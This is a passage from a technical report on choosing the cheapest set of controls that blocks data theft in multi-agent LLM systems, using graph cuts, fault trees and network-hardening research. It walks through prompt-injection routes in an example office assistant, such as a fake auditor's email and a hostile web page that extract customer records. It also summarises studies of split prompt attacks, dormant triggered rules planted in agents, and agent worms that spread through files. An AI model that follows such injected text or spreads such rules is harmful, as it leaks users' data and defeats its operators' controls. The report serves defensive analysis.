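Sometimes it makes more sense to remove an agent than a link. The same algorithm can handle this if we split each agent into an "in" half and an "out" half, joined by a new link whose weight reflects what is lost by switching the agent off. All the original links get infinite weight. In the office assistant, the Researcher must be removed because route 2-9 passes through no other agent, even though ATAG's formula ranks it last. Removing either the Reader or the Planner as well completes the cut.

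The algorithm takes one source and one sink. If there are several, people usually add an artificial source with uncuttable links to every real source, and an artificial sink with uncuttable links from every real sink. Jha, Sheyner and Wing use the same construction in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* for graphs with several starting and success states.

Joining the sources and sinks treats every path from a source to a sink as forbidden, which may be stricter than the company wants. The company might let emails influence outgoing messages and web pages influence web requests, and object only when emails influence web requests or web pages influence outgoing messages. Closing links 6 and 7 prevents both crossovers at a cost of 4, though the fake auditor's email would still work. With two or more such source-sink pairs to separate, finding the lowest-cost set of links is NP-hard in general.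 No known method solves every case in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, and finding one would prove P = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

Ties are common, and software that returns one minimum cut may not show that others exist. Ten separate routes of two links each have 1,024 minimum cuts, because the defender can pick either link on every route. A quick way to check for ties is to compute the minimum cut nearest the sources and the one nearest the sinks, as in the office assistant example. There is no tie if they are the same. If they differ, the company can choose between them using factors not included in the costs, such as which controls its staff already know how to run.

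### When one control closes several links

So far each control has closed one link. But if the Planner and the Researcher reach the internet with the same credential, revoking it closes links 8 and 9 together. One control can therefore separate source from sink even when closing any single link would not. In the minimum label cut problem, each link is labeled with the control that closes it, and the goal is to find the smallest or cheapest set of labels whose links form a cut. Zhang and Tang (2019) point out in *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* that the ordinary minimum cut is the special case in which every link has its own label.

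The flow method fails when links share a label, such as a credential they all depend on. For example, three agents might each sit on a separate route of two links. The first agent's links depend on the mail and storage credentials, the second's on storage and web, and the third's on web and mail. Revoking any two credentials closes all three routes, but revoking only one leaves a route open. With ordinary links, finding two routes that share no link would prove that at least two cuts are needed. Here any two routes share a credential, so that proof isn't available even though two revocations are needed.

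Jha and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem is NP-complete when the labels are attack techniques and a defence removes a technique everywhere it occurs. They showed that it is equivalent to the hitting set problem, in which each route is a set of labels and the task is to pick the fewest labels that include at least one from every set. Related problems can stay hard even when the graph is simple. *Minimum Label k-Cut on Planar Graphs* (Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that splitting a graph into a given number of pieces with the fewest labels is NP-complete on graphs whose loops never share a link, even if each label covers only a single link or three links that meet at one point.

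NP-hardness is the right description to use because stronger hardness claims have lost their support. Researchers often derived lower bounds for other problems by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, lists some of the bounds that depended on it. NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't give defenders a faster method in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the new algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory.

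#### What quick methods guarantee

The obvious shortcut is to apply the control that blocks the most open routes, recount, and repeat. This greedy method works well on the office assistant's nine separate links. Links 1 and 8 each lie on four routes, so a defender could start with either. Starting with link 1 leads to link 2 next, and starting with link 8 leads to link 9. Both choices give a minimum cut, though at very different costs.

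Jha and colleagues proved that a greedy choice never uses more than H(d) times the smallest possible number of labels, where d is the largest number of sets that any one label appears in and H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d. The factor is 2.45 for d = 6 and about 14 for d = 1,000,000. This guarantee can become weak in large graphs because the number of routes grows quickly. Thirty either-or choices in a row produce more than a billion routes, and the factor is then about 21. Counting the sets can also be slow, and Jha and colleagues give a fast method only for graphs without loops in which no attack appears twice on a route.

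Xu and Faragó (2019), in *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem*, report a better guarantee of 1 + ln |L|, where |L| is the number of labels. This is almost certainly a mistake. Zhang and Tang describe a proof that, unless P = NP, the best factor any fast method can guarantee grows faster than any fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size. Xu and Faragó's guarantee would contradict this result, which they also cite.

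Short routes allow a more useful guarantee. Suppose a defender picks any open route, applies every control on it, and repeats until no route is open. The chosen routes share no controls, so even the best solution needs at least one control for each. The defender therefore applies at most k times the smallest possible number of controls, where k is the number of links on the longest route. In the office assistant, k is five.

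*Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (Zhang, 2020) refines the method for long routes. It treats short routes as above, then finds an ordinary minimum cut in what remains. This second cut is small because a graph of limited size cannot contain many long routes that share no links. The paper extends the method to controls with different costs and guarantees a total cost of at most a constant times n^(2/3) times the minimum, where n is the number of nodes. For 1,000 nodes, n^(2/3) is 100, so the guarantee is too weak to guide a budget, although typical results may be far better.

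Linear programming has a similar weakness. It makes the problem easy to solve by replacing yes-or-no decisions with fractions. In the example with three credentials, half of each is enough to satisfy every route, for a total of 1.5 when the true answer is 2. Zhang and Tang proved that this gap can become very large on bigger graphs, so rounding the fractions does not guarantee a solution close to the smallest.

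For one agent workflow, NP-hardness may not matter much. A company choosing among twenty controls has about a million possible sets. Software can check each set by deleting the links those controls close and searching for a remaining route. Each check takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so a laptop can try every set. NP-hardness becomes an obstacle when software generates the graph for a fleet of agents with hundreds of shared permissions.

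Trying every set also avoids a flaw in the procedure that Jha and colleagues suggest, which first looks for a small set of attack techniques to block and then for the fewest measures that block them. A single measure might block a larger set of techniques, but the first step would already have discarded that set. Labelling links directly with the available measures solves this. If either of two measures can close a link, the defender can replace that link with two links in a row, one for each measure.

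### Why a choke point is not a cut

Security tools often recommend "choke points", and many find them by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a part of a graph lies on the shortest routes between other parts. For a link ℓ, the score is

B(ℓ) = Σ σₐᵦ(ℓ) / σₐᵦ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of nodes a and b with a route from a to b, σₐᵦ is the number of shortest routes from a to b, and σₐᵦ(ℓ) is the number of those that use ℓ. dos Santos (2026), in *Thinking in Graphs*, applies the equivalent score for nodes to the findings of an AI agent that tests networks for weaknesses. The paper recommends fixing the highest-scoring steps first and describes the result as a ranking of cuts.

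The office assistant shows how much the two can differ. Link 1 scores highest, with 5, followed by links 3 and 4 with 4 each, links 6 and 8 with 3.5 each, link 2 with 3, and link 9 with 2.5. A defender working down this list would first close links 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Closing these five of the nine links would cost 25, five times as much as the cheapest cut, and a hostile web page could still get data out along the path 2-9.

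This happens partly because the score counts routes between every pair of nodes, including pairs that are not a source and a sink, so the busy links around the Reader score well. The other cause is that the score ignores overlap. Once link 1 is closed, closing links 3 and 4 adds no protection against attacks by email.

Recalculating after each fix, as dos Santos advises, removes much of the overlap. Once link 1 is closed, link 2 ranks first, and the two together form a cut. The ranking leads to the cut that costs 16, though, because betweenness does not include the cost of closing a link. It may still be a sensible way to spend a budget too small for any cut, provided attackers favour short routes. Even then, the defender needs a separate reachability check to know whether a route is still open.

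## Fault trees and attacks that need several conditions at once

Closing links 8 and 9 keeps an attacker's text from reaching the outside by any route, which is more than the company needs if it worries only about its customer records. A hostile web page that makes the Researcher request some address (route 2-9) can leak those records only if the Researcher also has them. A leak requires the attacker's text, the records and an open exit to be together in one agent. Plain arrows can't express this requirement, but it can be drawn as a fault tree, a notation used by engineers who study how machines fail.

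### The top event and its gates

A fault tree starts from a single harmful event, the **top event**, and works down to the faults that can cause it. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, traces the method to Bell Labs, where engineers introduced it around 1960 to analyse a ballistic missile.

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early risk calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that the agency avoided further ones until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up fault trees sooner, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taught a course on them since 1975, and the course's teachers turned the material into the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which became the standard guide.

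*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses a small example about a canal lock in Utrecht. An underwater camera shows fish waiting at the lock. Members of the public who see one can ring an online doorbell to alert the lock's operator, who can also watch the camera directly. The top event is that the lock fails to open. This happens if the electricity fails or the alert fails (an OR gate), and the alert fails only if the public and the operator both fail to act (an AND gate). The gates work as in Schneier's attack trees, with faults in place of an attacker's steps. The faults at the bottom, which the analyst doesn't break down further, are **basic events**.

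Let Φ(S) = 1 if the top event happens when exactly the basic events in the set S have happened, and 0 otherwise. Standard fault trees have no NOT gate, so adding events to S can never change Φ from 1 to 0. Attack graphs rely on the same assumption, called monotonicity.

### Two opposite meanings of "cut set"

Fault-tree analysts call S a cut set if Φ(S) = 1, and a minimal cut set if no smaller part of S is also a cut set. The fish lock has two minimal cut sets. One is a power failure alone, and the other is the public and the operator both failing to act. A cut set in a fault tree is a way for the harm to happen, whereas a cut in a graph is what a defender removes to prevent it.

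In this report, a **minimal attack set** is a combination of conditions that makes the harm possible, with every condition needed. A **defensive cut set** contains at least one condition from every minimal attack set and includes only the conditions needed to do so. The fish lock also has two defensive cut sets: preventing the power failure and keeping the public watching, or preventing the power failure and keeping the operator watching.

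Fault-tree analysts call the defender's set the minimal path set, because the system works as long as those components do. The name is confusing for people from network security, where a path is what the attacker follows. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a convenient way to find these sets. The analyst swaps the AND and OR gates, replaces each fault with its absence, and lists the minimal cut sets of the new tree.

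Their recipe makes an error when it swaps gates that need k of their N inputs to fail. The swapped gate should need N − k + 1 inputs, but they give N − k. In their own example, a computer fails if two of its three memory units fail. It therefore needs two working units to keep running, but their formula gives one.

### Listing the attack sets from the top down

Vesely and colleagues demonstrate the standard method on a pump that fills a pressure tank. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full. If the switch sticks, a timer should cut the power after sixty seconds. The top event is that the tank bursts after pumping starts. With + for OR and · for AND, the tree is:

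```
burst          = T + pump overruns
pump overruns  = K2 + S · power stays on
power stays on = S1 + K1 + R
```

T is a defect in the tank itself, K2 a stuck relay in the pump's own supply, and S a stuck pressure switch. S1, K1 and R are the start switch, another relay and the timer, any of which can stick and defeat the emergency shutdown. The top-down method replaces each intermediate event with its definition until only basic events are left, then multiplies out the brackets:

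```
burst = T + K2 + S·S1 + S·K1 + S·R
```

Either of two faults can therefore burst the tank on its own, and so can any of three pairs of faults. With the authors' illustrative failure rates, the relay K2 accounts for 86% of the risk. To rule out a burst, an engineer has to prevent both T and K2, plus either S or all three of S1, K1 and R.

The authors set this tree as a class exercise many times. The most common mistake was to jump from the burst straight to the pressure switch, which misses K2. People who have read about prompt injection could easily make the same mistake with agents, going straight from "the records leaked" to "somebody sent a hostile email". The way to avoid it is to ask only for the immediate cause at each step, first which agent sent the records, then how it got them and why it sent them.

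Vesely and colleagues also give the design rule of putting AND gates as near the top of the tree as possible, so that no single fault is enough to cause the failure. They warn that a tree contains only the faults its analyst found credible, so it depends on premise (a), that nothing important is missing, just as much as an attack graph does.

### The office assistant with a stricter harm

The top event is now that an attacker obtains customer records through the office assistant. Each basic event is that a link, identified by a number, is open. In a fault tree for a machine, the basic events are breakdowns, but here open links are the normal state, and the defender spends resources to prevent them.

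```
leak                  = leak by Researcher + leak by Planner

leak by Researcher    = 9 · text at Researcher · records at Researcher
leak by Planner       = 8 · text at Planner · records at Planner

records at Researcher = 6
records at Planner    = 5 + 6·7

text at Researcher    = 2 + 1·4·6
text at Planner       = 1·3 + 1·4·5 + 2·7 + 1·4·6·7
```

The Researcher's part expands to 2·6·9 + 1·4·6·9. In the second product, link 6 carries both the attacker's planted note and the records, but it only has to be open once.

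The Planner has two ways of getting the records and four ways of getting the attacker's text, which makes eight products. Two of them turn out to be the same set of six links, {1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}. That set has members to spare, because {1, 4, 5, 8} is already enough, so it drops out. This leaves eight minimal attack sets in total:

- **Leaks by the Researcher:** {2, 6, 9} and {1, 4, 6, 9}
- **Leaks by the Planner:** {1, 3, 5, 8}, {1, 4, 5, 8}, {2, 5, 7, 8}, {2, 6, 7, 8}, {1, 3, 6, 7, 8} and {1, 4, 6, 7, 8}

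The email from the fake auditor corresponds to the set of links {1, 3, 5, 8}. The request travels over links 1 and 3, the records over link 5, and the reply leaves by link 8.

Large trees can have far too many sets to list. Ruijters and Stoelinga say that it is often enough to find the sets with few members, because many components rarely fail together. This shortcut is dangerous for attacks, because the links in a workflow are always open and an attacker deliberately combines them. If software listed only the sets with up to three links, it would find only {2, 6, 9}. Closing link 9, at a cost of 1, would then seem to protect the records, but the fake auditor could still get them in an email reply.

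### Choosing links that hit every set

A defensive cut set must include at least one link from each of the eight attack sets. Finding the smallest or cheapest one is the hitting set problem again, but there are only nine links, so a program can use the formula to test all 512 possible sets of links to close.

It can also be done by hand. No single link is enough, since {2, 6, 9} and {1, 3, 5, 8} have nothing in common. A pair must include 2, 6 or 9 to hit {2, 6, 9}. If it includes 2, only 1 completes it. Link 6 needs either 5 or 8, and link 9 needs 8. That gives four pairs, shown here with the invented costs from before:

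| Links to close | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| {5, 6} | Keeps the records away from both agents that have an exit | 3 |
| {6, 8} | Keeps the records from the Researcher and closes the Planner's exit | 5 |
| {8, 9} | Closes both exits | 5 |
| {1, 2} | Shuts out email and the web | 16 |

The cheapest of the eight larger defensive cut sets, {5, 7, 9}, costs 6, so {5, 6} is the cheapest overall.

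The set {5, 6} is not a minimum cut of the plain graph, because a route like 1-3-8 uses neither link. With 5 and 6 closed, an attacker can still get the assistant to send messages and fetch pages, but the assistant has no customer records to put in them. The assistant can also still read and answer email from strangers, which every cut on the plain graph prevented. For a company whose assistant exists to answer email, that matters far more than saving 2 units of cost.

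The result protects only the records. The Planner could still send fraudulent messages in the company's name, or pass on information from other people's emails, which it receives over link 3. Each of these is a separate top event and needs its own fault tree.

The cost of 2 for link 5 also assumes that staff will look up records for the Planner. If they paste a customer's record into the Planner's task, the record still reaches an agent with an exit. To avoid this, they would have to add the details after the Planner finishes its draft, and send the message themselves or through a channel the Planner can't use. Choosing {5, 6} is also less robust than choosing {8, 9} was on the plain graph, because {5, 6} would only tie with two of the other pairs if link 5 cost 4 instead of 2.

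#### A shortcut for larger trees

When the tree is too big to expand, two ordinary minimum-cut calculations give a quick answer. One separates the attacker's text from the exits, with a total weight of 5 here. The other separates the records from the exits, with a total weight of 3. Either cut prevents the leak, so the one with the lower weight is a valid defence.

It may not be the best defence, because a company can also mix the two approaches. Suppose it closes links 1, 6 and 7. Web text can still get out through the Researcher, and records can still get out through the Planner, but the two never meet. This costs 14 in the office assistant, so it isn't worth doing there. It could easily be the cheapest option for a company where one agent reads a lot of outside text but rarely needs records, and another constantly needs records but rarely needs outside text.

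### The "lethal trifecta" and the "Rule of Two"

People who build agents already use this AND gate as a rule of thumb. In 2025 Simon Willison named the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data outside the "lethal trifecta". Later that year Meta proposed its "Rule of Two", which says that unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: reading untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Both treat the three properties as inputs to an AND gate, where removing any one blocks the attack, so the developer can remove whichever the agent can most easily do without.

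The rule is easy to misapply when there are several agents, because it covers everything that can reach an agent, including through other agents and through memory. The office assistant's Planner doesn't have an inbox or a browser, but its tasks come from agents that do, and the formula above has four ways for an attacker's text to reach it. Someone checking one agent at a time might well pass the Planner by mistake. Memory carries the same risk across sessions, since a note that the Reader saved last week is still untrusted when another agent reads it in a new session.

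*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends the stricter rule that no single run of an agent should combine unrestricted reading of files or memory with unrestricted sending. This corresponds to separating the records from the exits. The rule applies whether or not the run includes untrusted text, so it has the big advantage that nobody has to decide which text to trust.

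The paper also splits data theft more finely, into five conditions. The agent must have access to a secret, something must trigger the theft, the agent must have the authority to act, an exit must exist, and the attacker must be able to receive and decode what comes out. The last condition gives the defender another place to intervene, since an exit is harmless if it leads only to recipients who won't pass the data on. That can be hard to guarantee, as with the image exit in ReLeak, where the data left through Microsoft's own Bing service.

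### Attacks that arrive in parts

In the office assistant, the attacker supplies the text, and the company supplies the records and the exit. Attackers can also split their own contribution into parts. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, from April 2026, studies an attack that combines an innocent-looking phrase in the user's request with an instruction hidden inside one third-party agent. The attack should work only if the phrase reaches that agent.

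The researchers tested three small open models, each with the agents connected in three ways. With both parts present, the attack succeeded in 23% to 33% of runs on average, depending on the model. After they optimised where to place the two parts and how the requests travelled, the averages rose to between 60% and 65%. Filters that look for hostile text did much worse against the optimised version, and the smaller filters caught almost nothing, probably because a filter that checks one message at a time examines only one of the parts.

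Real models can be attacked in this way, but the evidence for a strict AND gate is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper says that the success rate with only one part is close to zero. But in its results for the optimised attack, the hidden instruction alone succeeded in up to half of runs in one configuration, so for that system it is sometimes a complete attack set. The optimisation also made the phrase more likely to be routed to the compromised agent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's assumption that the attacker can't change the routing.

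"Success" here means that the compromised agent printed a marker word. This is a reasonable way to test whether the two parts activate each other, but a poor measure of damage. For instance, the paper reports that restricting tools doesn't reliably stop the attack, but an agent can print a word without tools, so this result shows little about whether restricting them would limit damage.

An attack that needs several parts gives the defender more conditions to remove, but each part is harder to recognise. This favours controls that don't depend on recognising the parts, such as a fixed list of which outside agents may handle which requests.

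### Six common conditions and three ways to spread

Satoshi Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, from August 2026, derives the cuts for its mass-deletion scenario from a formula of the same kind. A hidden rule lies dormant in many agents until a trigger activates it, and six conditions must hold however the attack spreads:

- **I:** a malicious rule is present.
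- **D:** it survives until the attacker needs it.
- **T:** something activates it.
- **A:** the software around the model lets the agent carry out a harmful action.
- **W:** an important target is within reach of that action.
- **U:** detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage.

The attack must also reach enough agents, and it can do so in three ways. A model or add-on that many agents share can carry the rule from the start (R_I), with a later broadcast of the trigger (R_T). Or the attacker can plant the rule after release, for example in shared memory (R_S), and then broadcast the trigger (R_T). Or infected agents can pass the attack on to each other (R_P). Altogether:

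```
harm = I·D·T·A·W·U · (R_I·R_T + R_S·R_T + R_P)
```

Matsuoka's Proposition 1 lists the minimal cut sets of this formula: each of the six common conditions alone, the pair {R_T, R_P}, and the triple {R_I, R_S, R_P}. The paper uses "cut set" for conditions whose removal blocks the attack, whereas a reliability engineer would use it for conditions that together let the attack succeed.

If any of the six common conditions is false, the whole product is false, which gives six cut sets with one member each. If all six hold, the defender has to make the bracket false. That requires blocking R_P, which is a complete way to spread by itself. The other two ways both need R_T, so the defender can stop them by blocking either R_T or both R_I and R_S. This gives two more sets, and there are no other minimal cut sets, so the proposition's list of eight is complete.

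Matsuoka warns that some cuts are harder to enforce than others, and this applies to the six single conditions. Removing I, D or T means recognising a malicious rule or its trigger, or knowing where every piece of stored text came from, and nobody can do that reliably. The other three can be removed with an **enforced control**, which ordinary software carries out outside the model and the model's output cannot overrule. A separate program can refuse bulk deletions (A), storage can be read-only (W), and the company can keep backups that no agent has permission to alter (U). A list of permissions in the agent's instructions doesn't qualify, because the model interprets it and an attacker may persuade the model to ignore it.

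Cutting U also shows that a defence's value depends on the choice of top event. Good backups stop the first deletions from becoming a permanent loss across the fleet, which is the event Matsuoka analyses, but they don't prevent the deletions themselves. Nothing comparable works for stolen data, because a company can't take back a customer list.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends on whether the ten conditions in the formula are right. Matsuoka found no public case of the complete attack and tested none of the cuts on a running system. The paper does give evidence that attackers have carried out most of the individual steps. That makes the scenario worth planning for, but doesn't show how likely the complete attack is.

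### When nobody can list the attack sets

Matsuoka's formula has three attack sets. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studies attacks that spread between agents through files, where the list of attack sets may never end. An agent writes hostile text to a file, an agent later loads the file into its model's input, and the model then does something dangerous, such as messaging another agent. In tests on three agent frameworks, one hostile message started a chain of three infected agents with no further human action.

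They describe the defender's task as a hitting set problem. Every dangerous chain consists of a write W, a later read R and a harmful action A. The defender chooses a set of cuts that contains at least one step from every chain, at the smallest total loss of usefulness. They don't try to solve this problem because it is NP-hard and the chains may be infinite in number and impossible to list in advance.

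If the list of files and agents is fixed, the number of minimal attack sets is finite even when there are infinitely many chains, because a chain that goes through the same file a hundred times needs the same links as one that goes through it once. The difficulty is that agents create new files and contact new agents while they run, so the list is never fixed.

Zha and Wang avoid this by choosing one place to cut for each class of material. New files then need no new analysis, as long as the software can identify their class.

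| Material | Where the chain is cut |
|---|---|
| Core configuration files | Agents can't write to them |
| Ordinary working files | Agents can write to them, but a tainted file can't enter the input of a model that still has dangerous permissions |
| Long-term memory | New entries wait in a separate store until they pass fixed checks |
| Email, web pages and other outside text | Agents can read it, but then lose their dangerous permissions |

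The last row is close to the Rule of Two, except that the software applies it while the agent runs instead of when someone designs the agent.

The rule for working files depends on the order of events, which an ordinary AND gate ignores. Here, reading a file and then writing to it is harmless, but loading a file after an attacker's text has got into it is dangerous. Vesely and colleagues describe a special gate for faults that must happen in a particular order, although they say engineers rarely need it. An ordinary AND gate would still lead to a safe defence, since it treats every order as dangerous, but the defender would have to forbid either the writes or the reads. Taking the order into account lets the defender allow most of both.

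Zha and Wang tested their defence on one of the three frameworks and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and did not disrupt normal work. They give no success rates or slowdown measurements, partly because the developers were still fixing the flaws. They also describe each cutting point as the least disruptive for its class, but they did not measure the alternatives, so the choice rests on their judgement. For example, forbidding the writes might be less disruptive for a company that rarely edits its working files.

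## What network security learned from choosing fixes by attack graph

Zha and Wang had to judge for themselves which cuts would disrupt the least work. In a company network, the administrators who look after the accounts and machines make that judgement, and they often refuse the fix chosen from the graph. Network security researchers have studied the gap between the best cut in the graph and the changes people will accept for two decades.

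### Minimum-cost hardening

In 2003 Steven Noel, Sushil Jajodia and colleagues observed that an administrator can't directly remove most of the conditions in an attack graph. If an attacker takes over a web server on the way to a database, for example, no setting switches off the attacker's control of that server. The administrator can only change what was true at the start, by patching a flaw, stopping a service or ending one machine's trust in another, for instance. Their method works back through the graph from the attacker's goal to write that goal as a logical formula of starting conditions, then picks the cheapest set of conditions whose removal makes the formula false. The defensive cut sets for the office assistant's customer records come from the same kind of calculation.

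Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012), in *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs*, pointed out that exact solutions don't scale to large networks. They also noted that earlier methods counted the cost of each fix separately, although patching many machines can cost little more than patching one.

Costing each patch separately can change which fix a method recommends. Suppose ten machines have the same flaw. Patching the first costs 5, because someone has to test the patch, and each further machine costs 0.2. A firewall rule that blocks the same attacks costs 8. A method that assigns a cost of 5 to every patch gets a total of 50 and recommends the firewall rule, but patching all ten machines would cost only 6.8. Albanese and colleagues therefore chose between actions that can each remove several conditions, much like the controls in the minimum label cut problem,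 which close several links.

All of this assumes somebody can supply the cost of each fix, but in a company with a hundred thousand accounts, nobody knows what would break if a given permission were removed.

### Heat-ray: learning the costs from refusals

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) tried to learn those costs from administrators' answers. They worked at Microsoft and studied one unnamed organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts.

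They worried about what they called an identity snowball attack. When Alice logs in to her computer, it stores a ticket that lets it act on her behalf. An attacker who takes over the computer can use the ticket on every machine where Alice has administrator rights, collect the tickets of whoever has logged in there, and repeat the process with those. In their graph, the nodes are machines, accounts and security groups (lists of accounts that share permissions), and an arrow means that one node can control another. The graph had about 4.5 million arrows and covered eight and a half days of logins in March 2007. They sampled 1,000 machines on which someone had logged in, and from 981 of them an attacker could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

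An ordinary minimum cut doesn't fit this problem, because it needs a source and a sink. Here any desktop could be the source, and the harm was the loss of a large part of the network, with no single target. Heat-ray instead looks for a sparse cut, which has a low value of

cost of the links removed ÷ number of pairs of machines separated.

A cut that costs 10 and separates a million pairs is therefore better than one that costs 1 and separates 5,000.

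Finding the sparsest cut exactly is NP-hard, so Heat-ray approximates it by sampling shortest routes and counting how many use each link. With the settings used in the paper, this is close to a sampled version of betweenness, the choke-point score that did badly on the office assistant. Betweenness suits Heat-ray much better because any machine could be an attack's starting point or its target, so routes between all pairs matter. Heat-ray also recalculates after each round of changes and accounts for the cost of each link.

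Heat-ray starts by giving every link the same cost. In each round, the administrator sees 900 proposals, two thirds of which cover a group of links, such as all the administrator rights of one security group. If the administrator accepts a proposal, Heat-ray treats the cost of removing the link as lower than the benefit it calculated. If the administrator keeps the link, Heat-ray treats the cost as higher than the benefit. A standard machine-learning method then re-estimates the cost of every link from twelve features, which count the accounts, groups and machines connected to each end.

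After ten rounds, the number of risky machines had fallen from 981 per 1,000 to 41. The authors also tried simpler rules, each with a similar allowance of proposals:

| Rule | Machines per 1,000 from which an attacker could reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Let powerful accounts log in to only one machine | about 776 |
| Remove rights from groups with many members and many machines | about 503 |
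| Both of these rules together | about 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

The second of these rules found 167 groups whose rights could be removed, slightly more than Heat-ray's 160, but still left about half the machines risky. This suggests that which groups lose their rights matters more than how many do, although the comparison also includes Heat-ray's other kinds of change. The simple rules also ranked everything only once, while Heat-ray reanalyzed the network after each round, so some of its lead may come from recalculating.

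Learning the costs helped less than the overall result might suggest. In the first two rounds, when the worst problems were obvious, a version that gave every link the same cost left the number of risky machines only 2.6% higher than Heat-ray did. The difference averaged 21% over the next six rounds and shrank to 7% in the last two.

All of these results come from deleting links from the graph and counting what was still reachable, without attacking the network before and after. The measure also counts a machine as safe even if an attacker could reach 900 others from it.

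### What the administrators could give up

The authors themselves decided which proposals were acceptable, using guidelines they had worked out with the organisation's administrators. They accepted 1,745 of the 9,000, or about one in five. All ten rounds took less than three hours, including up to half an hour of computing time, so they spent about a second on each proposal. That is enough time to apply a rule of thumb, but far too little to ask a server's owner whether a permission is still in use. The acceptance rate is therefore best treated as an estimate of what administrators would agree to.

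One of the three kinds of accepted change dealt with machines that gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members, often because someone had once needed to give many people access quickly and had then forgotten to withdraw it. Heat-ray removed the groups' rights and gave them back to the accounts that actually used the machine.

Other changes dealt with automated scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account and left a valuable ticket on each. The organisation needed the scripts, so the fix was to have a script create a temporary account on each machine, do its work there, and then delete the account. Converting one existing script this way took fewer than twenty new lines of code.

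The largest group of changes restricted where powerful accounts could log in. An administrator who manages hundreds of servers may need rights on all of them but rarely needs to log in to them all directly, because standard tools can make many changes remotely without leaving the more dangerous ticket behind.

The breakdown by kind lists 160, 228 and 1,829 changes, a total of 2,217, but the text gives 1,745. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but either way most of the changes were restrictions on logins. These weren't the most valuable changes, though, since the first round included none of them and its 78 changes cut the number of risky machines from 981 to 453.

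The organisation had to keep some links. One powerful account needed to log in to tens of machines, and someone who maintains a server can't do their job without the right to update its software. Many of the links it could remove were left over from old tasks or had safer substitutes. A link that seems too disruptive to remove may therefore be easy to replace.

### Active Directory and the right to refuse

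Heat-ray's kind of graph is now in everyday use. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions, and free software such as BloodHound can draw an attack graph of it. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) describes this type of graph as the one attack graph model that many practitioners use.

Microsoft recommends sorting accounts and machines into tiers, with Tier 0 for the accounts that control everything. Nothing in a lower tier should be able to control anything in a higher one, and a Tier 0 administrator should never log in to an ordinary desktop. Companies drift away from this as people change jobs, cover for each other and take shortcuts. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites a 2025 report that about 70% of users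 in the networks surveyed had a route to Tier 0.

One response is to accept that some routes will stay open and use a fixed amount of effort well. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) gives the example of an administrator who has one eight-hour day and needs an hour to check and block each link, so the budget is eight links. The task is to choose the eight links that, when blocked, most reduce the attacker's chance of success. This approach drops premise (d), that closing every route is the right aim.

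Another response is to ask the administrator during the calculation. In *Limited Query Graph Connectivity Test* (2023), a tool proposes removing one link at a time, and the administrator agrees or insists on keeping it. The process ends when no route is left, when the links that must stay already form a complete route, or when the tool reaches its limit on questions. The second outcome means that no acceptable cut exists, so the company needs a defense other than removing links. Ngo suggests decoys, which are fake accounts or machines that raise an alarm when an attacker touches them.

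Ngo also tried showing the administrator a whole route and asking which link on it should go. The administrators in the experiments were simulated. Each link has a confidence score for how safely it can go, and the simulated administrator picks link e with probability

P(e) = score of e ÷ sum of the scores on the route.

On a route with scores of 6, 3 and 1, they pick the first link 60% of the time.

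Ngo tested this on artificial networks and on the Active Directory of a real organisation, with 125,444 nodes and almost 1.2 million links. On nine of the artificial networks, the minimum cut had three or four links and the process took between 3.6 and 4.6 proposals on average. The real network had a minimum cut of eight, but with up to thirty proposals allowed, the six strategies for choosing routes averaged between 18.5 and 18.8. The strategies hardly differed from each other, so a cleverer algorithm would probably not have closed much of the gap. (Ngo had to guess the tiers from machine names and account flags, so the eight is approximate.)

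The office assistant shows where the extra proposals come from. Suppose the company wants to keep attackers' text from reaching the outside, and its administrator always gives up the lowest-cost link on the route shown. If the tool shows route 1-3-8 and then 2-9, the administrator gives up links 8 and 9, which closes every route at a cost of 5. But if the tool starts with 1-4-5-8, the administrator may well choose link 5, which costs only 2. If the tool then shows 1-4-6-7-8, 2-7-8, 2-9 and 1-3-8, the administrator gives up links 6, 7, 9 and 8. The company has now lost five links at a cost of 11, although each choice was sensible. A tool can repair some of this at the end by checking whether any removed link can be restored without reopening a route. Here links 5, 6 and 7 could all be restored.

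Ngo says the route-based method is guaranteed to close every route if it can ask enough questions. The guarantee holds because the simulated administrator must always choose a link to remove. A real administrator may reply that every link on a route is necessary, which the yes-or-no version can detect. Ngo acknowledges elsewhere in the thesis that some links can't be removed, so a practical tool would need a "none of these" option.

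### Exact optimisation against simpler rules

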